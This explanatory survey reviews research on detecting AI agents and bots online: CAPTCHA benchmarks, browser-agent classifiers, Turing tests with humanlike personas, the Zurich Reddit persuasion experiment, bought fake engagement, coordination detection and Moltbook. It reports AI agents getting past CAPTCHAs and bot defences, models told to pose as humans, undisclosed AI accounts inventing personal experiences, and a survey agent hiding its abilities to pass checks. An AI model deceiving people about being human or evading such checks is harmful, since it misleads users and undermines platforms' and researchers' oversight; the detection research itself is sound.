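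These habits vary by product. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that work from screenshots moved the pointer between clicks and typed character by character. Anthropic's agent in those tests was a different product from the browser extension in *FP-Agent*, so a rule such as "agents never move the pointer" would have caught the extension but missed the screenshot agent.

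The drop on unseen tasks suggests that the classifier had partly learned how each agent handles a particular page. The scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so they may understate how well the classifier told agents from people. Wang and colleagues compared it with Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The classifier detected all seven agents, but unlike Cloudflare's product, it had been trained on them.

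The test set contained only about 109 human sessions, so, as with TRACE-Bot, a near-perfect score doesn't rule out many false alarms. Even if the sessions were independent and the classifier made no errors on them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, if agents made 1% of visits, only 27% of the visits it flagged would come from agents. Undergraduates are also a narrow sample. People who navigate by keyboard and let a password manager fill in forms would produce few pointer movements and enter text instantly, much like some of the agents.

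In November 2026, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an agent could pass the defences they tested, although some timing differences remained.

### CAPTCHAs and the gap in ability

A site can set visitors a task instead of relying on their ordinary behaviour. One such task is the CAPTCHA, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". In a 2003 paper, Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed basing these tests on problems that AI could not yet solve.

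The value of a CAPTCHA depends on the gap between the pass rates of people and software. If people pass 95% of the time and software passes 5%, the total variation distance between their results is 0.9, and one test gives a balanced accuracy of 95%. If better software passes 90% of the time, the distance falls to 0.05 and balanced accuracy falls to 52.5%, even though the puzzle and the people have not changed.

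CAPTCHA designers have repeatedly changed their puzzles as software learned to solve them. They began with distorted text, then moved to photographs, visual reasoning, and puzzles that require clicking and dragging. Some newer systems, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3, score the visitor's cursor movements, cookies and device history, and usually set no puzzle. These systems again depend on telling human browsing traces from automated ones.

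Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, measured the gap in the first half of 2026. They gave eight AI models ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. In one version, only the final answer counted. For five of the types, a harder version had stricter puzzles, for instance requiring more exact alignment. For eight, another version also checked the record of actions, so that a correct slider position counted only if a plausible drag had led to it. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of four models passed.

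| Model | Distorted text | All ten types | Harder puzzles | Actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 90 | 62 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 74 | 24 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 70 | 37 | 26 |
| Grok 4 | 98 | 58 | 9 | 11 |

Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer separates these models from people. When the benchmark checked actions, the score of the strongest model on plain puzzles fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight puzzle types. The models could often work out the answer but not make the movements the rules required. A platform that adopted such rules would also need to know how many people they reject.

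These *HLL* results don't compare the models with people, but *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) does. People solved 98.8% of its puzzles at the first attempt, while every agent tested had a low success rate. The agents often looked at the right part of the page but chose the wrong action, such as pressing "submit" when they should have dragged something.

These results come from models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Even a test that visitors pass only 45% of the time is a weak barrier if the site allows retries. If attempts are independent, a visitor with that pass rate has an 83% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

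Fayolle and colleagues tested defences that websites use, including reCAPTCHA v3, a puzzle from the company Prosopo and several Cloudflare products. Between January and May 2026 they sent 12 tools to nine protected test sites. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every defence and every combination of them when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Browser Use, running on the same model, failed the Prosopo puzzle, so success again depended on the software around the model.

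Cloudflare's free bot blocking admitted even cURL, a simple command-line downloader that openly identified itself. The researchers think this was because their requests came from university addresses with a good reputation.

CAPTCHAs still stop many simple scripts and make large-scale automation more expensive. But passing one no longer shows that a person was present. It never showed that the person was the account's owner, because bot operators can pay workers to solve the puzzles.

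### Asking for proof of a language model

Some websites now want agents as visitors, but ordinary scripts can send junk requests to services built for agents at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes reversing the CAPTCHA, so that visitors must provide evidence that a language model interpreted information, chose an action or produced a response during the interaction.

In their test, the service's program picks some facts at random, such as the attributes of several objects, inserts them into a long report, and asks a question about the report. The program can compute the answer from the facts it chose, but the visitor sees only the text and has to understand it. The reports had a median length of about 820 words. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%, with individual models scoring between 85% and 100%. Two scripts that relied on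 keywords and fixed patterns answered 21% and 4% correctly.

A service could widen this gap by asking more questions. If attempts were independent, the better script would answer three in a row correctly only 0.9% of the time, compared with 90% for an average model but 61% for the weakest. Each question uses an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The two scripts were very simple, so a more capable program without a language model might do better.

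Anyone willing to spend three or four minutes reading the report could pass the test, while the models typically answered in one to six seconds. The test therefore distinguishes visitors who can understand a text from scripts that cannot, but it would need a time limit to distinguish people from models.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from ordinary browsing. They recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by 12 people, several scripted bots and three agents. Some bots ran fixed scripts through the same tools that agents use, and their network fingerprints matched the agents'. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and one labelled all 600 test visits correctly. All the mistakes confused bots with agents. In the worst case, a classifier took 47 of 360 bot visits for agents. The classifiers recognised every human visit, but there were only 24, from four people.

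Passing the challenge shows that a model took part, but not that the operator is well behaved, since a language model used to write spam will also pass. The operator could also use the model for one challenge and a script for everything afterwards. If one pass allowed 1,000 requests, the 1,647 tokens would average less than two per request. Xu and Li note that more frequent challenges would raise this average, but would also burden honest agents.

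### Whom the agent acts for

Suppose two customers of an online shop use the same version of the same agent to post reviews. One gives her honest opinion of headphones she owns, and the other is paid to praise headphones he has never tried. In both visits, the agent pastes the text and its pointer jumps to the button. A detector that identifies the agent perfectly gives both reviews the same label, so if the shop removes both, it loses an honest review.

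The label is enough for some purposes, such as when an advertiser pays only for human attention. A shop might also accept purchases from agents but exclude their clicks from the score that ranks its products. Both uses depend on whether a human is acting, and the software's traces are good evidence of that as long as agents keep leaving them.

When an agent posts a review, votes or follows an account, the site may need to know whether the person behind it has already voted, holds the opinion expressed or has taken money for it. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a train ticket, which a site may welcome while blocking other automation. Even an agent's operator is harder to identify when the agent runs in the user's own browser, because it can share the user's network address and cookies. A company can have its agent sign its requests, but a signature that identifies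 the company doesn't show who the customer is or why the agent is visiting.

These experiments also labelled each session as entirely human or entirely automated, but a visit can mix the two. Someone with an agent in a browser extension can compare products by hand and then let the agent fill in the order form. One label would misdescribe part of that visit, and a ranking system would need separate labels for the person's clicks and the agent's.

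## Experiments with planted accounts and human judges

In a laboratory, researchers know which visits come from an agent because they sent it. They can be equally certain on a live platform if they create fake accounts or buy fake engagement for their own posts, then record who detects it. If they plant 100 fake accounts and the platform removes 40, its recall on those accounts is 40%, and there is no need to argue about the labels as critics did over Botometer. This test doesn't measure precision, because the researchers don't know how many genuine accounts the platform removed in the same weeks. To measure both kinds of error, researchers have to show judges genuine accounts as well as automated ones.

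### Five minutes with a person and a machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held both conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide. The median game had eight messages.

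Some models received background information about the game and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators mistook the machine for the human over 1,023 games.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
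|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not guessing, and its low score suggests that they were not. A few paragraphs of persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so they mattered more than the choice between the two newer models.

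The researchers repeated the five-minute test with 205 new Prolific workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMA won 56% and ELIZA 17%. The longer games had nearly three times as many messages, but this did not help the interrogators.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games, so they were responding to a real difference between its conversations and people's but misreading it, although these results are often summarised as showing that people and models are indistinguishable. If the two kinds of conversation had the same distribution, interrogators would have picked the machine half the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human in 73% of games. If we treat the two conversations in a game as independent, the AUC bound implies a total variation distance of at least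 0.26 between their distributions. Jones and Bergen accept that outperforming people could count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but point out that some people also seem more human than others. A detector trained on the transcripts might still have caught this persona, at least until an operator toned it down.

### Which questions helped

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. Few did so, however, and those who did may just have been better judges. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in both groups.

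In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested whether judges could tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person in Finnish. They expected the model to struggle because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They let the model write its own role prompt and told it to match the length of the human's answers. Each judge put at least three questions to a person and the model, with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count.

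Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Those who relied on what they knew about language models did somewhat better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is an easy standard to meet with 36 games. With 17 correct out of 33 firm verdicts, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 35% and 67%.

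Other formats are harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, found that human judges were 73% accurate, while nine AI models acting as judges averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. A platform therefore can't assume that a general-purpose model will recognise other models better than its users do. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions and judged which of the others were human, and people sometimes took models for humans. An older game, described in *Who are you?* (2026), gave more than 1.5 million players two minutes with a single partner. They correctly identified their partner as human or bot in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of those against a bot.

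All these judges knew that they might be talking to a machine and could ask it questions. Someone scrolling through a forum usually isn't looking for machines and doesn't question the accounts that post there. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) came closer to those conditions by asking over 1,000 people to tell bot posts from human ones in discussion threads, but its participants were also looking for bots. Researchers have to deceive people to find out what they notice when nobody has warned them.

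### Four months on r/changemyview

A team at the University of Zurich planted accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. According to the abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 without disclosing that AI had written the replies.

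For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. In one version, a model also predicted the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the drafting models used these predictions. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. Because of the delay, any detector that looked for implausibly fast replies would have missed these.

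According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a wrong verdict in a Turing test, because nobody asked the users what they thought, and some may have kept their doubts to themselves. The comments were also easy to miss, since the team reported posting 10 to 15 a day in a forum that averages 7,000.

Reddit's own systems detected more than its users did. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team launched 34 accounts and that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. That is a recall of 62%. At a combined 10 to 15 comments a day for four months, the other 13 accounts would have written between 1,200 and 1,800 comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after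 backlash* puts the experiment's total at 1,783, so these 13 accounts probably wrote most of the comments despite the early bans.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, as quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*. But Reddit said it had not known the experiment was happening, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Both statements can be true if Reddit's filters caught accounts one at a time without linking them to a common operator.

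A score based on deltas would have ranked these accounts above nearly all of the forum's users, even though a delta looks like a good signal, since a person awards it deliberately and explains why. About 18% of the personalised replies earned one, compared with 3% of ordinary users' replies, which put them in the 99th percentile of users. (The team left out posts that the posters later deleted, more than half of the total, so the rates may not hold for all 1,061.) The posters may well have sincerely changed their minds, even though some of the people who had supposedly persuaded them did not exist.

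### The objections to the Reddit experiment

Some accounts posted made-up personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described surviving statutory rape at 15 and another that discussed Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't.

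The researchers replied that people who have agreed to take part in a persuasion experiment do not behave as they would towards a real manipulator. This is a fair reason for not warning each user, but it does not explain why the team bypassed the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal, but the team then decided not to publish, so outsiders can judge the claims about detection only from a short abstract.

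*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the released comments, argues that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult communities as well as get consent from individuals. Deception has continued in a milder form in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), where researchers used the same software to give Reddit awards from accounts described as bots and from one described as a "longtime fan and lurker". They did not ask for consent and planned to tell users afterwards in a public post.

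### Do platforms stop test bots?

A less intrusive approach is to test the platform rather than its users. *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) compared the written rules of eight platforms (X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn) with what happened when researchers ran bots on them. The bots used Selenium, a common tool for automating browsers, and GPT-4 wrote their posts. They were able to log in and post on all eight platforms.

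This shows that a bot could get past each platform's defences, but not how often bots do. If a platform stopped half of all new bots, a single test bot would still have an even chance of getting through. An account that posts only a few harmless messages also gives a platform little to detect and little reason to act. The Zurich accounts posted more, and Reddit hid most of them within two weeks.

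A platform may even penalise an account for being honest that it is automated. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) tested a fact-checking account on YouTube whose profile described it as an AI agent. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and the paper suggests this was either because they contained links or because they openly said a bot had written them.

### Buying fake engagement

The largest planted tests use accounts that other people built. Since 2019, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has bought fake engagement for its own posts and measured how much of it remains online. In the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) registered 28 accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. They published 126 posts on non-political subjects and ordered likes,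 comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. The study counts all paid engagement as fake, whether or not software produced it.

The sellers delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 different accounts. The report gives the cost as €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction. It also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, and the two parts of that bill add up to roughly this amount, so the first €252 may be a mistake. The order of magnitude is probably right, since the experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments came to about $230. A standard basket of engagement was most expensive on X and cheapest on Bluesky, although €10 would still buy 156,000 views on X.

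After five weeks the researchers checked which of the accounts still existed. They had also followed the engagement itself for four weeks.

| Platform | Price of a fake account | Accounts removed | Engagement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | 96% | 30% |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 21% |
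| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 17% or 32% |

The report gives conflicting figures for TikTok, so the table shows both. The platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024, so enforcement has improved a good deal.

For a ranking system, though, the last column, on engagement, matters more than the one before it, on accounts. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted over half the accounts but none of the engagement. Any score computed from those public counts would still have included likes from accounts the platform had removed. This problem is easier to solve than detection, because the platform has already identified the accounts as fake and only needs to apply that decision to their past activity.

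The prices also give a rough estimate of the cost of a fake account that lasts five weeks. If accounts on sale survive at the same rate as those in the experiment, the cost is about 1 cent on Instagram, 7 cents on X and nearly €18 on VKontakte. Only the VKontakte figure looks high enough to deter an operator.

Creating accounts was also fairly easy. The researchers' software automatically registered accounts on TikTok and YouTube without meeting a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram required one, but a third-party service could solve it. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the automated accounts, which shows that a platform can be strict at registration and lenient later.

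When the researchers reported a sample of the fakes, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed only 2.5%. These figures are low partly because X had already removed the accounts it found easiest to recognise. TikTok's response is more revealing because it shows that the platform could act once outsiders identified manipulated posts. It removed the fake activity on the posts the researchers showed it but left similar activity on the rest.

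#### Advertisements and payments

In the advertising test, the researchers ran adverts from purchased accounts and bought fake comments on the adverts. Within three days, the number of comments that appeared on Instagram was 340% of the number ordered, compared with about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok was therefore the strictest platform for comments on adverts, although it was among the weakest for ordinary posts. The adverts also gained 206,234 views, but these should not count as bought engagement because the researchers expected adverts to attract views naturally.

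Payment records are one kind of outside evidence that could expose a seller. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to follow the ten payments and could reliably trace only four. The other six went through services that pool many customers' money. One seller, apparently in Russia, had received an estimated $265,261 over two years.

#### What a purchase can't measure

A public counter doesn't necessarily show which likes the ranking formula counts. A platform could ignore a suspicious like when it ranks posts but still display it, and an outsider would record a failure. A like could also lift a post for a day before disappearing from the counter.

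On average, about 76.5% of orders arrived within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign of better defences, but a seller might also slow delivery to make it look natural.

The posts were also small and harmless, and a platform with limited staff may reasonably put election interference first. That is only a partial excuse, because hundreds of the same accounts were also being used on Facebook to follow pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources and posted footage of missile launches and naval operations. Buying from the cheapest sellers also tests only the cheapest fakes, so the results are weak evidence about a patient state-run network with well-kept accounts.

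### AI respondents in paid surveys

Online surveys pay people per response, so a fake respondent earns money directly. Researchers usually screen respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. It passed standard attention checks 99.8% of the time. It also got past logic puzzles, and it passed "reverse shibboleth" questions, which ask for something a machine can do and most people can't, by not showing that it had the ability.

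Suppose that 95% of people pass a given attention check, the rest failing because they lost concentration, and that 5% of respondents are AI agents like Westwood's. Among those who pass, the share of agents is 5.2%. The check still removes careless people, but passing it makes a respondent very slightly more likely to be an agent.

Westwood concludes that survey researchers can no longer assume a coherent response is a human one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) answer that this overstates the case and conflates distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood rejected their reply in May 2026. Their group includes a current employee and a former adviser of Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents and so has an obvious interest in the question. The survey firm Verasight, in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), takes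 the danger more seriously but also has a product to sell. It notes that agents answer substantive questions differently from people, so undetected agents would bias results, not just add noise.

Much of the disagreement is about how many respondents already use AI agents. Westwood's design cannot settle this, because an agent built by a researcher shows only what is possible. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that looked for such agents and concluded that they were not yet present in large numbers. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, but Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who studies survey fraud, called the work rigorous. Any such study would miss an agent good enough to pass every check.

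Pinzón and others worry more about people than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes a global industry of people who trade advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker identities. Many responses that looked automated turned out to come from people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the fee. Their answers would be worthless even though they would pass any test for a human respondent.

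## Field studies of coordination and of platform enforcement

Unlike researchers who plant accounts themselves, investigators of a real campaign have to work out who controls the accounts. Any single account may look ordinary, so they compare accounts with each other. For example, 23 Twitter accounts took the name @GullyMN49 within five days in March 2017, although a single change of username would be unremarkable. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, suspect that someone was trying to keep a notorious persona active and avoid suspension.

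Similar behaviour is evidence that accounts are not independent, but platform rules on coordination depend mainly on whether operators are honest about who controls the accounts, which similar behaviour doesn't show.

### Finding accounts that act together

Pacheco and colleagues' method begins with a guess about what independent users would rarely have in common. Investigators choose a trace that would reveal it, such as the links an account shares, the order of its hashtags or the half-hour periods in which it posts. They discard accounts with too few traces to judge, then measure how similar each pair of remaining accounts is. They keep only the most suspicious pairs, group the accounts these pairs connect, and read what each group posted.

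Suppose 1,000 equally popular news links circulate in a week, and accounts A and B each post 20 of them. Cosine similarity, a common measure of overlap, is then the number of links they share divided by 20. If they share 12, their similarity is 0.6. Two people choosing independently would share an average of 20 × 20/1,000 = 0.4 links, so 12 is far more than chance would explain. If a third account shares 10 links with A and 11 with B, the three form a cluster.

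An investigator with 10,000 accounts compares about 50 million pairs, and chance alone would give roughly 1,200 of them five or more links in common. Five would also look suspicious in a single pair, since the probability of five or more is only about 1 in 41,000. If the investigator requires eight, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.03.

Popular links make chance overlap more likely. Suppose ten of the links are major news stories, each shared by half of all accounts, and every account also shares 15 of the other 990. About one in nine pairs of independent accounts would then have five or more links in common. High activity also increases overlap. Two accounts that each share 200 of 1,000 equally popular links would have about 40 in common by chance.

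Pacheco and colleagues allowed for popularity by giving rare items more weight, but in most of their case studies they chose a cutoff without calculating what chance would produce. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, for example, they kept the 1% of pairs with the most similar images. This left 315 accounts in three clusters, one in favour of the protests and two against. Even a dataset in which nobody coordinates has a most similar 1%, so passing the cutoff is not in itself evidence of coordination. The researchers inspected the clusters by hand and proposed a statistical baseline as future work.

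### Testing similarity against chance

Two of the same researchers helped to build that baseline in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a list of which account used which item. The null model shuffles the items among the accounts while keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before, so any similarity that remains is due to chance. The researchers approximate this shuffling with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. The p-value for a pair of accounts is roughly the share of draws that are at least as similar as the real pair.

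In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9, meaning that chance would usually have made them even more similar. Two accounts that each use hashtags ten times typically have a similarity of about 0.2 by chance, but for two accounts with 500 uses each, it is above 0.9. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag many accounts just because they are active.

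Silva and colleagues combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and links by multiplying the p-values, first across the three traces and then across all of an account's partners. They tested several versions on nine campaigns that a platform had attributed to state-linked operations, comparing the campaigns' accounts with ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75. It separated the groups almost perfectly for one Venezuelan campaign, but its AUC for one Iranian campaign was 0.34, meaning that the ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the campaign's.

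These scores cover only the accounts with enough activity to compare, which were 4,937 of the 9,822 campaign accounts in the nine datasets. A platform relying on this method would have missed the other half.

Operators can also hide the similarity between their accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) discusses the risk of dilution, in which accounts perform many irrelevant actions to hide the coordinated ones. If A and B each post 180 more links that the other does not, their similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.06. A test against chance might still catch them. With 100,000 equally popular links in circulation, two accounts posting 200 each would have fewer than one in common on average, so the 12 that A and B have in common would still be extremely unlikely by chance.

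### Supporters set off the same alarm

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores topics and communities, so it can mistake shared interests for coordination. Suppose two fans of a singer each share 20 of the week's 1,000 links, all from the 40 that are about her. They will have about ten links in common even if they have never met. A method whose baseline treats all 1,000 links as equally likely choices predicts only 0.4 links in common, so it flags the pair.

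Coordinated accounts may belong to activists. Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order on a single day in October 2018. The largest cluster had 404 accounts, whose owners had used an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump whenever gun violence killed someone and called for stricter gun laws. Over a longer period the cluster grew to 1,175 accounts. The detector correctly flagged these accounts as not acting independently, but people who lend their accounts to a cause they support are not necessarily deceiving anyone.

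Political campaigns also organise supporters this way. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls coordinated social media efforts by supporters "a routine campaign practice". *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that coordination, inauthenticity and harm can each occur without the others. For example, a single fake account run by one malicious person is inauthentic but uncoordinated. The same paper describes good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination.

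Meta judges whether campaigns deceive people about who is behind the accounts. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most content in manipulation campaigns is not provably false and would be acceptable from authentic audiences. Facebook instead prohibits hiding the organisation behind a campaign, exaggerating its popularity or evading enforcement. It calls the organised form "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which, according to EU DisinfoLab (2021), Gleicher originally defined as a joint effort by pages or people to deceive others about their identity or activities. EU DisinfoLab objected that the term had no clear definition and that its meaning varied between platforms.

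Meta has changed its definition of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". An earlier version of the policy required that fake accounts be central to the operation and that its operators be trying mainly to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped the second requirement, and the current test is whether false identities are central and whether the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem authentic. A network with no political aim could therefore qualify now when it would not have before, so counts of networks from different years may not be comparable.

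Meta's rule protects a fan club in principle, but it depends on who controls the accounts, which a similarity network doesn't show. Fifty accounts that share the same links could belong to fifty fans or to one office with fifty logins. Device records and network addresses might distinguish the two cases. A ranking system meant to count only independent opinions could discount both clusters without distinguishing them, but a platform that wants to ban the office and spare the fans has to tell them apart.

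### Campaigns with real people in them

Many coordinated accounts don't look automated. In three of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts were more likely than other accounts to have high bot scores. But in two of the three, most coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores. A platform that removed only apparent bots would have left much of each network in place.

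*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) examines how accounts' behaviour changes over time. The researchers turned each account's posts, reposts and replies into a string of letters, divided it into groups of four actions and measured how much each group differed from everything before it. On their scale from 0 to 1, ordinary users' changes clustered between 0.1 and 0.3. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, so similar patterns of change can be a sign of coordination. For some campaigns, however, including one in Uganda, the differences from ordinary users were small. The researchers note that detection is especially hard when a campaign employs real people.

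Those people may not know who they are working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, in The Record, covers OpenAI's October 2026 description of a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff apparently did not know who was running it. A worker there could have one account in their own name and believe everything they posted. They would pass any check that they were a distinct person, and if a platform asked who employed them, they would answer honestly but incorrectly.

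OpenAI had evidence that a social media platform would normally lack, because the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. The deception was between the operators and their staff, and the staff's posting histories need not have shown it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's security staff had seen a looser version of the same problem, in which real people unwittingly posted memes that influence operators had created. Such a post is sincere and comes from an independent person, but it also serves the campaign.

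### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its accounts were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. These posts made international news as signs of what AI does when left alone. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reversed the usual search for bots among human accounts and asked which of the supposedly autonomous accounts had people steering them.

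Security researchers at Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Anyone with an agent's access key could post as that agent.

Li's test uses the agents' schedule. OpenClaw, the software that ran them, wakes an agent at regular intervals, and Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. When an agent wakes, it reads the forum and decides whether to post. A person can also tell the agent to post at any time, which should make the gaps between its posts less regular.

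The coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean, measures this irregularity. Suppose one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, and the CoV is 0.18. Another agent posts in a burst and then falls silent, with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 15.5 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.6 hours and the CoV is 1.66. Li classified authors with at least five posts as follows.

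| CoV | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares cover 9,838 authors. Another 46,094, or 82% of the total, posted too rarely to classify, so the test identified only 2.7% of all authors as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced.

#### What irregular timing can show

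An autonomous agent may wake on schedule but not post every time. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a CoV of 0.71 and falls into the unclear group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

The accounts that Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that visits every four hours can visit only six times a day. If it posted twice on each visit, the short gaps between paired posts would give it a high CoV. Many of these accounts may have visited more often, which OpenClaw allows, or may have been simple scripts. Regular timing is evidence that a timer published the posts, but a person could still have written them.

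Li had no independent record of which agents people were steering, so the main check on the method came from the shutdown that followed the security breach. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and every agent needed a new access token when it returned. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people had returned first to the agents they were steering, which would support the classification.

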